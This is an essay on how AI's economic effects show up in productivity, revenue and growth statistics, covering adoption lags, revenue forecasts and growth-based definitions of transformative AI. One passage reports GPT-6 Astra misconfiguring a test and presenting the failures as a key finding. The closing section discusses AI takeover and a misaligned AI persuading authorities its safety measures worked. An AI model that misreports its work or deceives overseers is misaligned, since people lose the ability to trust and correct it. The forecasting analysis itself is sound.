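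Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate the hidden assets from share prices. If investors value a firm at much more than its recorded assets, the difference may reflect its training, software and procedures. Earlier research had found that each dollar of computer equipment was associated with as much as $12 of market value, with a standard error of about $4. Their updated analysis estimates that true US total factor productivity was 11.3% above the official level at the end of 2004 and 15.9% above it at the end of 2017. If so, official figures understated growth by about 0.3 percentage points a year over that period, and software was a major cause. Firms had been buying software for decades by 2017, so the investment phase can last that long.

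The same work found that AI's effect on measured productivity was small but growing. The 2018 version calculated that it would take about $107 billion of hidden investment in 2017 to explain the whole slowdown in US growth. Firms would have had to spend $2.70 to $4.10 on unrecorded reorganisation for every dollar of recorded AI investment. The 2018 version found this plausible for 2017 but not for earlier years, when AI investment was much smaller. In today's economy of about $31 trillion, $100 billion of hidden investment would reduce measured output by about 0.3%.

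Share prices are a risky guide to hidden assets because excessive investor optimism about AI would inflate the estimate of capital. The J-curve is also hard to test while it is happening, because productivity growth would be weak whether firms were investing wisely or wasting their money. Economists could tell the two apart only later, by checking whether productivity growth rose.

### The slowest task sets the pace

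Firms can also gain little from a fast new tool because most jobs combine several tasks that depend on each other. An engineer who writes code in minutes still has to find out what the customer wants and get the finished program approved. If AI makes a share s of the job k times as fast and leaves the rest alone, output per hour is multiplied by

1 ÷ ((1 − s) + s/k).

An engineer might complete one project in a 40-hour week, spending 32 hours (80%) on coding and 8 hours on meetings and approvals.

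| Speed of coding | Hours per project | Projects per 40-hour week |
|---|---|---|
| As before | 40 | 1 |
| Twice as fast | 24 | 1.7 |
| Ten times as fast | 11.2 | 3.6 |
| Instant | 8 | 5 |

Even if coding took no time, the engineer could finish at most five projects a week, because each would still need eight hours of other work. Speeding up coding from ten times as fast to instant would be a huge gain in capability, but it would add only 40% to output.

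The limit no longer applies if AI can also do the remaining work. Cutting the 8 hours to 4 would raise the maximum from five projects to ten. A model that improves steadily could therefore have a modest effect on output for years, then a large one soon after it can do the last difficult task.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2026), in *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*, think some of that work will resist automation. They describe much knowledge work as a sandwich of deciding, executing and delivering. AI shrinks the middle layer, but they think better capabilities alone won't be enough to shrink the other two. They think the evidence is already strong enough to reject the idea that mass layoffs will follow once AI crosses some capability threshold, even in fields with few regulations. The experience of software supports them so far, but it comes from models that could only write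 code, so it doesn't show whether a model could also decide what to build.

### Slow customers or missing skills?

All of these explanations assume that AI models are capable enough and that the world is slow to use them. Patel considers this an excuse. He describes a conversation between a biologist and an AI researcher. The biologist's work included deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage (a type of immune cell) or only looked like one. The researcher replied that this was a standard image-recognition problem and that one could easily train a model for it.

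Patel thought the reply missed what makes human workers valuable. Each laboratory prepares its slides differently, and each job contains hundreds of small tasks that change from day to day. A person learns these tasks from experience and a few corrections. A company that had to build a separate training process for each one would spend more than it gained. On this view, when a firm takes a year to fit AI into its work, the delay comes from the model's limitations, because a good new employee wouldn't need a year.

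Narayanan and Kapoor think the main obstacles to AI's effects lie in organisations and laws, and say that even a breakthrough in capability shouldn't count against their forecast that those effects will be slow. Prospect magazine reports that they expect AI to take decades to transform most fields, partly because of safety, and that they have studied hospitals' trials of AI that predicts medical conditions. Narayanan adds that slow adoption can hold back capability itself. He argues that models have already learned what they can from the internet and now have to learn from use, and he compares this to self-driving cars, which took decades to develop.

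Both sides think that AI still has to learn on the job, but they disagree about what happens once it can. Patel's comparison with skilled immigrants, who often find work quickly, is a good argument that capable AI would sell quickly, but a weaker argument that other economic effects would follow as fast. Even a highly skilled foreign surgeon may need years to get a licence. And a new employee usually fits into a firm's existing structure, while the largest gains from electricity came only after owners rebuilt their factories.

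GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, fits both accounts. You and Bye estimate that it earned at most tens of millions of dollars a year, and OpenAI's revenue took off only after the launch of ChatGPT. Baily and colleagues emphasise the interface. People had used the earlier models through computer programs or a website for experimenting, while ChatGPT let anyone type a question. That supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view that turning a model into a product is a separate stage. But the models had also improved, and OpenAI dates fluent conversation to GPT-3.5, the generation behind the first ChatGPT. Since the model and the product changed together, we can't tell from the two-year delay which mattered more.

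The slow uptake of ChatGPT's "thinking" models is better evidence for slow diffusion, because users already had access to them but mostly started using them only when OpenAI made model selection automatic.

Coding agents are the strongest evidence for Patel's view. In February 2026, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy wrote that they basically didn't work before December 2025 and basically worked afterwards (quoted in Willison 2026). You and Bye suggest that they crossed a critical threshold around the release of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025. Anthropic's run-rate revenue then more than tripled in the first three months of 2026. Slow customers were largely not the cause of weak coding agent sales in mid-2025, since the same customers bought quickly once the product worked.

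But Patel was too pessimistic about the pace. In December 2025, Patel expected AI models to start earning hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030, after significant progress on learning from experience. By the end of September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had already passed a combined run rate of $120 billion.

### Months for revenue, years for productivity

The delay between a new capability and revenue has become short in software, where conditions are unusually favourable. Programmers try new tools early, tests can catch many of the errors in a program, and no law reserves coding for licensed humans. Many customers also already had accounts and paid by the token, so they could spend more without a new contract. Anthropic's existing customers seem to have provided most of its growth over the past year. They had already completed the slow process of first purchase and approval, so a better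 model could raise sales within weeks.

You and Bye ask whether each new level of capability starts its own wave of adoption or whether all of them share one wave that will eventually run out. Coding agents look like a new wave, but they spread mainly through customers whom the previous wave had already reached. A hospital that has never bought AI still has to do the work of adopting it, so the rapid sales of coding agents are weak evidence that AI for medicine or law would sell equally fast.

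Fast revenue growth doesn't imply fast productivity growth either. Firms can buy tokens for experiments that fail, or buy them during the expensive early part of the J-curve. In September 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor expected the world of 2027 to look much like that of 2025. US productivity growth has stayed close to its average since 2019, which is consistent with their expectation so far. The delay between coding agents and a visible rise in national productivity is therefore at least a year, and several more years are plausible given how long electricity and computers took.

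Some of this apparent delay occurs because the AI market is still small, as the markets for steam engines and early computers once were. Generative AI accounts for around one-thousandth of the world economy, according to You and Bye. Even if customers immediately got $3 of extra output for every dollar they spent, world output would be only about 0.3% higher. At the same return, spending would have to grow tenfold within two years to raise output by about 3%, or 1.5% a year. That is roughly the smallest gain that would stand out in two years of US data.

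## How closely does revenue follow capability, and can its growth be extrapolated?

Revenue can respond to a better model within weeks, so it is more likely than other economic measures to keep up with capability. The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. This table compares that rise with You and Bye's growth rates for the combined run-rate revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic.

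| Period | Growth in combined revenue | Trend in best ECI score | Revenue growth per 15 ECI points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 3.1-fold | 14 points a year | 3.4-fold |
| 2025 | 4.7-fold | 14 points a year | 5.2-fold |
| 2026, to August | 7.5-fold annual pace | 14 points a year | 8.7-fold |

The table applies an average trend to every period, including most of 2024, which came before that trend began. Even so, the last column more than doubled, whereas it would have stayed roughly the same if each point of capability raised revenue by a constant percentage.

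The link was looser still in 2023. Epoch AI's *OpenAI’s revenue has been growing 3x a year since 2024* (2025) estimates that OpenAI's revenue grew at a rate of 13.8x a year between March and December. That was faster than in any year since, but the company's best model improved only modestly over the same period. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March, and its best model in December was still a version of GPT-4.

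Whether revenue has grown faster than capability depends on the scale used to measure capability. For a model at the level of GPT-5, a year's gain is about 9% on the ECI, 21% on Ho and colleagues' original scale, and 7.6-fold when converted into the length of task a model can complete. Revenue grew 4.7-fold in 2025, which is faster than capability on the first two scales and slower on the third.

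A forecaster can avoid this problem by asking how many points go with a tenfold rise in revenue. If revenue is R at a score of E, the relationship is

R = R₀ × 10^((E − E₀)/s),

where R₀ and E₀ are today's values and s is that number of points. If Epoch AI doubled all its scores, s would double too, and the predicted revenue wouldn't change. But the formula still assumes that each point multiplies revenue by the same amount, and the table gives little support for that.

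A single score also hides differences between kinds of work. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra an overall score of 166 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 164, but Fable 5.1 leads 167 to 164 on software benchmarks alone. Coding accounts for much of what businesses spend on AI, so the model with the best overall score may not be the one they spend the most on.

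### What makes revenue grow

An AI company's revenue is the number of people who use AI, multiplied by the company's share of them, how much each one uses, and the price per unit of use. Better models can raise all four, but each can also change for other reasons.

Changes in market share affect revenue growth most when it is measured for a single company. Between the start of 2025 and the end of September 2026, Anthropic's revenue run rate rose about 71-fold, from $1 billion to $71 billion, while the combined run rate of Anthropic and OpenAI rose about 19-fold. The difference, a factor of nearly four, came from Anthropic's growing share of the combined total, so the combined figure is a better guide to AI progress.

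The effect of diffusion on revenue is harder to separate from the effect of better models. If use everywhere spread as fast as it did among the American workers in Bick and colleagues' survey, new users account for less than a fifth of revenue growth in 2025, measured in logarithms, and higher spending per user accounts for the rest. But heavier use can also be a form of diffusion. A firm that tries an AI model with ten employees in January may roll it out to a thousand by December, even if the model never changes. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that near-daily use of AI has more than doubled, which could reflect better models, growing familiarity or both.

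A clean test would be to stop all improvement in models and see whether revenue kept growing. You and Bye think it almost certainly would for a while. They also think that if combined revenue passes $300 billion a year by August 2027 and capability then freezes, AI will still eventually become a trillion-dollar industry, which implies that diffusion alone could roughly triple sales. The closest thing to such a test is OpenAI's growth in 2023, which suggests that a new product can bring in money for many months even if the model behind it doesn't improve much.

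Prices can fall while capability rises. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set an ECI record of 174 in November 2026 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*), yet it costs considerably less than Fable 5.1, at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, recommends it for hard, long or complex tasks but finds it no better than the older Claude Opus 5.5 for most everyday purposes. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, likewise think it isn't worth its price for many tasks. A record-setting model can therefore bring in little money from customers whose work older models could already do.

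Computing capacity also limits revenue, because companies need computers to produce the answers they sell. Bogaart and colleagues report that the AI computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If that continues, total capacity will eventually grow at the same rate. For revenue to grow 7.5-fold a year, revenue per unit of computing would then have to triple every year. Developers can achieve some of that increase by running models more efficiently or moving computers from training to inference, but a company that already uses half its computers for inference can at most double that share.

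### Anthropic's slow third quarter

Anthropic's run rate rose only about 9% in August and September 2026 together, while OpenAI's grew 70% over the third quarter as a whole.

Mowshowitz attributes Anthropic's weaker quarter mainly to the quality of its models relative to its rivals'. Many users disliked Claude Opus 4.7, 4.8 and 5 but were impressed by GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic's data retention rules also put some buyers off its Fable models. Price cuts, a shortage of computing power and perhaps the time of year also held revenue back.

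Only some of these causes relate to capability, and the most important is how a developer's models rank against its competitors'. Customers have no new reason to switch between two developers whose models improve equally, but a developer that improves less than its rival can lose business even though its product is better than before. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI, put the frontier at 161 on the ECI in mid-August, and by November the record was 174. Yet an analyst who saw only Anthropic's accounts might have concluded in September that AI progress was stalling.

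Some of that 13-point rise may come from changes to the index. Fable 5.1 scored 164 in Lee's comparison, but Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, gave its score as 166 in late October. Two points is about seven weeks of progress at the usual pace. Without those two points, the frontier still advanced about as much in three months as it normally does in nine.

### A test on real work

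Models with high benchmark scores may also fail to bring in revenue because they can't yet do the jobs customers want done. Epoch AI tested this by giving six models 11 realistic tasks from its own work, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart). Staff had written a rubric for each task, listing the standards they would expect a human employee to meet. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch AI could safely hand the task over to the model.

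*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch AI's house style but designed a graph too cluttered to read. The models did better on clearly defined tasks such as coding and data analysis.

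Epoch AI repeated the test in November with newer models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of the six models, including the two with the highest ECI scores, met the standard for employees.

A model that scores 65% may save less than 65% of the work, because it may have met the easier standards and missed the harder ones, and someone still has to find the mistakes. If a report takes an employee ten hours to write, and checking and repairing an AI draft takes seven, the draft saves three hours. A draft that needed no checking would save all ten, so the last improvements in quality can be worth more than all the earlier ones. Hong and colleagues suggest that this is one reason economic effects have lagged behind benchmark scores.

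The test is small and covers a single research organisation. It also leaves out at least one success, a basic chart-making task that Epoch AI removed because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably in one try. Epoch AI now partly automates that step. If testers keep removing tasks that models have learned to do, the models will always seem to fail, however much work they take over.

The Remote Labor Index, which tests AI on paid freelance projects, shows how quickly a pass-or-fail measure can change. Its main score is the share of projects on which evaluators judged the AI's work at least as good as the professional's. The newsletter Import AI (2026) reports that the best score rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 16.1% in July 2026, when Claude Fable 5 set the record. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives Fable 5 a slightly lower score of 15.8%.

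Ho and colleagues' S-shaped formula offers one explanation for exponential revenue growth alongside steady gains in capability. While a model's success rate is low, each equal gain in capability multiplies it by nearly the same factor, but that factor shrinks as the rate approaches 100%. Suppose that the rise from 2.5% to 16.1% is one step on such a curve. A second step of equal size would raise the rate to 59%, and a third to 92%. Successes would increase 6.4-fold, then 3.7-fold, then 1.6-fold. If customers paid a fixed price for each successful project, revenue would grow by the same factors, so its growth would slow even if capability kept improving at the same pace. Growth would speed up again only if customers found harder work to pay for.

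### The loop from revenue to better models

In the loop that You and Bye describe, revenue is a cause of capability as well as an effect, because it pays for the computing power that better models need. Anthropic had raised $141 billion from investors by October 2026 and still had $131 billion, according to Mowshowitz, so revenue has covered most of its spending.

Whether such a loop can sustain itself depends on how strongly revenue responds to computing power. Suppose a company spends a fixed share of its revenue on computing, and its revenue is proportional to

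C^b,

where C is its computing power. If b is 0.5, a doubling of computing raises revenue by 41%. That money buys 41% more computing, which raises revenue by another 19%, and so on. The rounds get smaller, and computing ends up at four times its starting level. In general, an outside boost by a factor of m eventually becomes m^(1/(1 − b)) when b is below 1. When b is 1 or more, the rounds don't shrink and growth continues until something else stops it.

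It is hard to estimate b from past data because computing power, algorithms and the number of users all grew together. Chip supply is also a limit. If factories can't make more chips, extra revenue only bids up the price of existing ones. Anthropic met this limit in the third quarter, when it paid high prices for short-term computing power.

A revenue slowdown, caused by a recession for example, could slow progress in capability a year or two later, even if researchers had no shortage of ideas. Epoch AI estimated that the deals OpenAI signed with Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom in 2025 implied about $1.3 trillion of spending over a decade, and it expected OpenAI to scale back these plans if its revenue fell short of projections.

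### Extrapolating to the size of the world economy

If revenue R grows by a factor of g every year, the number of years until it reaches the size of the world economy W is

ln(W/R) ÷ ln g.

With W at about $110 trillion and R at the $105 billion of August 2026, the result depends heavily on the growth rate.

| Annual growth | Where that rate comes from | Years to $110 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3-fold | Median for seven US companies that grew from about $10 billion to $100 billion | 26.5 |
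| 2-fold | One stage of a gradual slowdown | 10 |
| 3-fold | You and Bye's extrapolation | 6.3 |
| 4.7-fold | Combined growth in 2025 | 4.5 |
| 7.5-fold | Combined pace in 2026, to August | 3.5 |

You and Bye call their six-year figure very naive and not really a reasonable forecast. They use it to show that within about six years, either growth slows or AI dramatically reshapes the economy. This argument is sound, but it is consistent with both a slowdown in 2027 and a transformation in 2032, so it can't be used to predict which will happen.

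The comparison with GDP is also loose because revenue isn't the same as value added, but You and Bye reasonably set this problem aside, since a new industry earning more than $10 trillion a year would be a dramatic change by either measure.

AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) includes a similar calculation, in which revenue starts at $20 billion in late 2025, grows 4.1-fold a year, and reaches $100 trillion around the end of 2031. The forecasters note that every earlier fast-growing technology sector eventually levelled off, but they think AI might be an exception because it can in principle do everything. They give the method some weight, but point out that revenue trends change all the time and that nobody knows what level of revenue would mark the arrival of human-level AI.

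Unexpectedly high or low revenue hardly changes the date at which this extrapolation reaches $100 trillion. By the end of September 2026, combined revenue was about $121 billion, roughly twice what the extrapolation implied. Starting from that higher figure, with the same growth rate, brings the date forward by only about half a year, to mid-2031. If growth fell to threefold a year, the date would move back to late 2032. A lasting change in growth is therefore much more useful than one good year for forecasting when AI might transform the economy.

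### One curve or several

You and Bye also offer a less dramatic interpretation, in which revenue growth is a stack of S-shaped curves, one for each major product. The surge that ChatGPT and GPT-4 started had slowed to about threefold growth by 2024. The surge from coding agents may slow too, unless AI reaches another threshold, such as completing large projects alone or automating office work outside programming.

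If revenue follows the same kind of S-curve as adoption, its growth rate at any moment is

r × (1 − R/K),

where r is the initial growth rate and K is the most the product can ever earn in a year. Suppose growth begins at a 7.5-fold annual pace.

| Revenue as a share of its ceiling | Annual pace of growth |
|---|---|
| 10% | 6.1-fold |
| 50% | 2.7-fold |
| 90% | 1.2-fold |

Early on, a product whose revenue will level off at $1 trillion grows at almost the same pace as one whose revenue will level off at $10 trillion. Revenue data can't distinguish the two until growth has slowed noticeably, and by then another product may have started its own growth curve.

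Growth may already have slowed during 2026. The two companies' combined run rate rose from $30 billion to about $55 billion in the first quarter, an 11-fold annual pace, then nearly doubled again in around four months, a 7-fold annual pace. Because the dates and amounts are uncertain, You and Bye warn against taking these calculations literally.

Anthropic's annualized revenue growth depends heavily on the period measured. *The tables have turned on AI sceptics* (2026) points out that its revenue tripled in one quarter at the start of the year, an annual pace of about 80-fold, and calls it stupid to project that rate over the rest of the year. The annual pace was 1.7-fold in August and September, 4.9-fold in October, and 14-fold over the first ten months of 2026.

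If growth slows gradually, AI revenue will take much longer to match the size of today's world economy than if growth stays constant. You and Bye describe a path on which growth falls from threefold a year to twofold, then to 50%, then to 20% or 30%, as at today's large technology companies. From $121 billion in September 2026, revenue on that path reaches about $1.1 trillion in 2029. At 25% a year after that, it would take about two more decades to match today's world economy. The possibility of such a slowdown is a good argument for longer timelines if AI is like earlier technologies, but a much weaker one if AI can eventually do most jobs, because then nothing would limit revenue growth until AI had taken over much of the economy.

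### From revenue to automated coding

The AI Futures Project has also tried to link revenue to a specific capability. Its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) forecasts when an "Automated Coder" will arrive, meaning an AI so good at programming that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. It estimates the necessary capability from the length of coding tasks that models can complete, from how much AI speeds up engineers, and from revenue.

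For the revenue method, the AI Futures Project fits the leading developer's annualised revenue to its ECI score. So far, revenue has risen tenfold for every 15 ECI points, and 15 points is about one year of progress. The forecasters then guess the leading company's revenue when it first has an Automated Coder, and calculate when revenue will reach that level. If the ECI rises steadily, this gives the same result as extrapolating revenue over time. The results differ only if progress changes speed, for instance because data-centre construction slows or AI starts to accelerate research.

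The forecasters expect slower growth than the tenfold trend implies and use a median of 5- to 7-fold a year. If the right threshold were $300 billion, Anthropic would reach it in July 2027, growing 6-fold a year from $81 billion at the end of October 2026. A threshold ten times as high would delay the date only until late 2028. When growth is fast, an error in the threshold has less effect on the date. If growth fell to 1.5-fold a year, the same tenfold error would move the date by almost six years.

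The AI Futures Project acknowledges that the fit ignores other causes of revenue growth, such as profit margins and the share of computing power that developers use to serve customers. The project gives the most weight to the engineers' speedup, because the speedup an Automated Coder would provide is clearer than the revenue it would earn.

All three methods gave similar dates, which Kokotajlo counts as a reason for slightly more confidence. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because all three use the same model and the same assumptions about growth in computing, and the same people chose the uncertain inputs. They tried not to look at the results while choosing them, but concede that they may have been subconsciously biased. Their final forecasts still differed widely. Assuming that companies go as fast as they technically can, the median date for an Automated Coder was November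 2027 for Kokotajlo, January 2029 for Halstead and January 2030 for Lifland.

### How past forecasts have done

Short extrapolations of OpenAI's revenue have worked well. In October 2025, Epoch AI calculated that the company's revenue run rate had grown 3.2-fold a year since the end of 2023, and expected it to exceed $20 billion by the end of 2025. It reached about $20 billion. Extending the same trend gives $50 billion for the end of September 2026, almost exactly the reported figure. But at the end of June, the run rate was only about $29 billion, compared with the $38 billion implied by the trend, so a forecaster who checked that summer would have thought the trend had broken.

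In the third quarter of 2025, OpenAI projected revenue of $100 billion for 2028. To get there from $13 billion in 2025, its revenue would have to grow 2.3-fold, 2-fold and 1.6-fold in the next three years. Epoch AI found no company that had increased its revenue from around $10 billion to $100 billion in three years. Tesla and Meta, the fastest US companies, took seven years, and ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, took five. Epoch AI concluded that OpenAI would probably miss the target.

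That judgement now looks too pessimistic. The plan implied about $30 billion of revenue in 2026. Based on the reported run rates and second-quarter revenue, OpenAI will book roughly $34 billion this year even if it stops growing after September. To earn $100 billion in 2028, it would need to grow only about 1.5-fold a year from its September run rate. Anthropic has departed even further from the precedents, as its run rate rose from $9 billion to $81 billion in ten months. Run rate overstates a fast-growing company's revenue over the past year, but Anthropic's growth is unusual even after allowing for that.

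| Forecast | Expected | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, OpenAI's run rate at the end of 2025 | Over $20 billion | About $20 billion |
| AI Futures Project's 4.1-fold trend, combined run rate in September 2026 | $58 billion | About $121 billion |
| OpenAI's plan, its revenue in 2026 | $30 billion | On course for about $34 billion |
| OpenAI's plan, its revenue in 2028 | $100 billion | Open |

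About half of the AI Futures Project's forecast error came from a starting figure that was too low, since the two companies' combined run rate was already about $30 billion at the start of 2026. When a reader of the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) asked what OpenAI and Anthropic would be earning by the end of the year, the forecasters replied that they had no confident answer.

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a detailed scenario in which AI begins to automate its own research, is the longest public test of extrapolating revenue. Its fictional leading company earns revenue at a rate of about $100 billion a year by mid-2027. That figure assumes that revenue triples each year, a trend based on only about two years of data. Anthropic would need growth of less than 1.4-fold a year from October 2026 to reach that level on time, so revenue is, if anything, ahead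 of the scenario.

Capability was not ahead of the scenario over the same period. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project judged that events were moving at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace overall, with the speedup from AI in software research especially far behind. A forecaster can therefore predict revenue correctly while being wrong about the capability that was supposed to produce it.

By November the group had changed its mind about the pace of AI progress. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because of AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that this put AI's contribution to research five months ahead of the scenario. All of them now expect an AI that can replace the best human researchers to arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. The simple models behind the new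 forecast extrapolate research skill, engineers' reported speedups and the share of research tasks that AI performs, rather than revenue. Anthropic's revenue growth had slowed in the quarter before METR reported this speedup.

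## Can growth statistics tell us that transformative AI has arrived?

A forecast of advanced AI needs a definition that people can check afterwards. Several forecasters have based their definitions on economic growth, because governments already publish the figures and people don't have to agree on what counts as intelligence.

One of the best-known definitions of transformative AI, which Ajeya Cotra wrote for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, is software with as much impact on the world as the Industrial Revolution. In the AXRP interview *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), Cotra translates this into growth ten times as fast as before. The factor of ten comes from history, since world output grew about 0.1% a year before 1700 and about 1% a year after 1850. The world economy now grows 2% to 3% a year, so transformative AI would have to raise growth to 20% or 30%.

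The definition also requires growth to speed up tenfold only if people use the software everywhere it would be profitable. If governments banned such software, it would still be transformative, but growth might not change. Growth statistics could therefore confirm that transformative AI had arrived, but they couldn't rule it out.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, used economic growth to define the speed of AI "takeoff", meaning how suddenly AI would change the world. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had earlier defined it by duration. According to AI Impacts, Bostrom's slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. It was unclear what would count as the start or end. In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), Christiano called takeoff slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within one year. Even a slow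 takeoff would be extraordinarily fast by historical standards, since doubling in four years requires average growth of 2^(1/4) − 1, or about 19% a year. Doubling in one year requires 100% growth.

Christiano expected a slow takeoff because a worse version of a technology is usually easier to build and arrives first. If a worse version of human-level AI had almost as much impact, growth would pass through 20% and 50% on its way to 100%. Christiano thought the best counterargument was that humans achieved far more than chimpanzees despite being closely related to them. But evolution never selected chimpanzees for their ability to do science, whereas developers will try to make even their weaker AI systems useful.

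### A contract and a chief executive's test

OpenAI and Microsoft once had a financial test for artificial general intelligence (AGI). OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, and the companies' partnership agreement said that Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved it. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces how the companies decided what would count as AGI. According to a December 2024 press report, their 2023 agreement required systems that could generate the maximum profits owed to OpenAI's earliest investors, about $100 billion in total.

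That is less than 0.1% of one year's world output, and the investors could have received it over many years. An ordinary software company could earn as much without transforming anything. Profit also depends on competition and costs, so a developer could build human-level AI and still lose money. Willison recalls a joke by the columnist Matt Levine in which a superintelligence brings such abundance that nobody needs Microsoft's products.

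In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an independent panel of experts would verify any declaration of AGI. Six months later, OpenAI (2026) announced that its payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Microsoft also keeps a licence to OpenAI's models through 2032. Willison concludes that the AGI clause is no longer in effect.

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, proposed a much harder test in February 2025. In an interview quoted by Futurism, he called companies' own declarations of AGI "nonsensical benchmark hacking" and said the real benchmark was the world economy growing at 10%. He was loose about the number, and TechRadar's *Satya Nadella says AI is yet to have its Excel moment* quotes 10%, 7% and 5% from the same conversation. Later that year, according to GeekWire's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella has a formula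 to gauge the long-term success*, he said AGI would have arrived when the developed world was growing at 10%. The restriction to developed countries is sensible, because a poor country can grow that fast by adopting technology that already exists elsewhere, as China did for decades.

| Test | Annual growth | Time for output to double |
|---|---|---|
| World economy now | about 3% | 23 years |
| Nadella's lowest figure | 5% | 14 years |
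| Nadella's main test | 10% | 7.3 years |
| Christiano's four-year doubling | 19% | 4 years |
| Cotra's transformative AI | 20% to 30% | 2.6 to 3.8 years |
| Christiano's one-year doubling | 100% | 1 year |

AI has not brought any developed economy close to sustained growth of 10%, so the growth test remains unmet. In July 2026, Nadella still linked AI's success to growth. *Nadella sets a condition for the AI boom on CNN* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported his warning that the boom would end badly unless AI raised GDP. His expectations had changed by November, when Slashdot's *Satya Nadella Says He's AGI-Pilled Now* (2026) reported that he described himself as "AGI-pilled" about AI's possible effects on the economy.

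### How steady progress can produce a sudden jump

*A slow takeoff might still look fast* points out that AI could improve gradually and still fail Christiano's test for a slow takeoff. While AI accounts for a tiny share of output, even very rapid growth in that share hardly affects the total. By the time the effect is obvious, the economy may be about to double within a year.

A reply to the post, evidently from Christiano, works through the simplest case, in which AI is a perfect substitute for human workers and total output is AI output plus human output. If AI output triples every year, the first one-year doubling of total output begins when AI produces as much as humans do. The next table compares this with a case in which AI output grows tenfold a year, holding human output constant in both.

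| Year | Total growth if AI output triples each year | Total growth if AI output grows tenfold each year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.4% | 0.01% |
| 2 | 7.1% | 0.1% |
| 3 | 20% | 1.1% |
| 4 | 50% | 11% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% |
| All of years 1 to 4 | 1.98-fold | 1.13-fold |

With a little ordinary growth in human output, the tripling economy doubles in the first four years and barely qualifies as a slow takeoff. The economy with tenfold AI growth is far from qualifying. In the third year, an observer in that second economy would see AI adding about 1% to output, two years before output doubled.

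OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue has been more than tripling each year, which would suggest a fast takeoff if AI's output kept growing at that pace until it matched everything humans produce. But AI and people also complement each other, so an engineer with a good AI model may produce more than the two would separately, which brings some of the growth forward. The reply in *A slow takeoff might still look fast* raises the chance of a fast takeoff from 30% to between 40% and 50%, with most of that probability close to the boundary with a slow takeoff. It predicts that a slow takeoff is very likely if AI revenue reaches tens of trillions of dollars before AI becomes transformative. The two companies' combined revenue is still far below that.

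Ordinary growth today can therefore support opposite conclusions. Suppose world output will double within a single year for the first time in 2030. If takeoff is slow, output must first double between the start of 2026 and the end of 2029. If it grows 3% in 2026, it must then grow by an average of about 25% a year for the next three years. Someone confident that takeoff will be slow should conclude that transformative AI is further away, while someone confident that it will arrive by 2030 should conclude that takeoff will probably be fast. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, said that Cotra and Christiano mostly drew the first conclusion, while he drew the second.

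### Losing control before growth speeds up

In 2020, Kokotajlo objected more fundamentally to using growth as a milestone. People who want to reduce the risks from AI need to know how long they have to act, so the important date for them is the "point of no return", when they lose most of their ability to influence the outcome. They might lose it gradually, over months or years.

Kokotajlo argued that faster growth and the point of no return would both be effects of more capable AI. He doubted that anything else, such as fusion power or space mining, would accelerate world growth in the next 20 years. But the capabilities that speed up an economy may differ from those that let an AI system or a small group take power, and each effect has its own delay. Expecting the two events at about the same time would require reasons to think that both the capabilities and the delays were similar. He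 compared using GDP trends to predict AI with using temperature trends to predict how much fossil fuel people will burn.

In several of his scenarios, the point of no return comes before growth speeds up. An AI system that costs $1 million a day to run is too expensive to replace ordinary workers, but a political faction might pay that for a brilliant strategist. Faster growth requires new factories and products, which take time to build, but power can change hands quickly, as when Hernán Cortés conquered Mexico in about two years. A badly designed AI system might not need to conquer anything if it could persuade the authorities that its safety measures had worked. Rival governments might also keep their best AI for themselves, so that it never reached the wider economy.

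Prices for a fixed level of AI performance have since fallen about tenfold a year. At that rate, a system that costs $1 million a day would cost $10,000 a day after two years, which shortens the period in which AI is useful to a faction but too expensive for businesses. The hoarding scenario looks more realistic than it did in 2020, since staff at OpenAI and Anthropic are already debating whether to keep future models for internal use.

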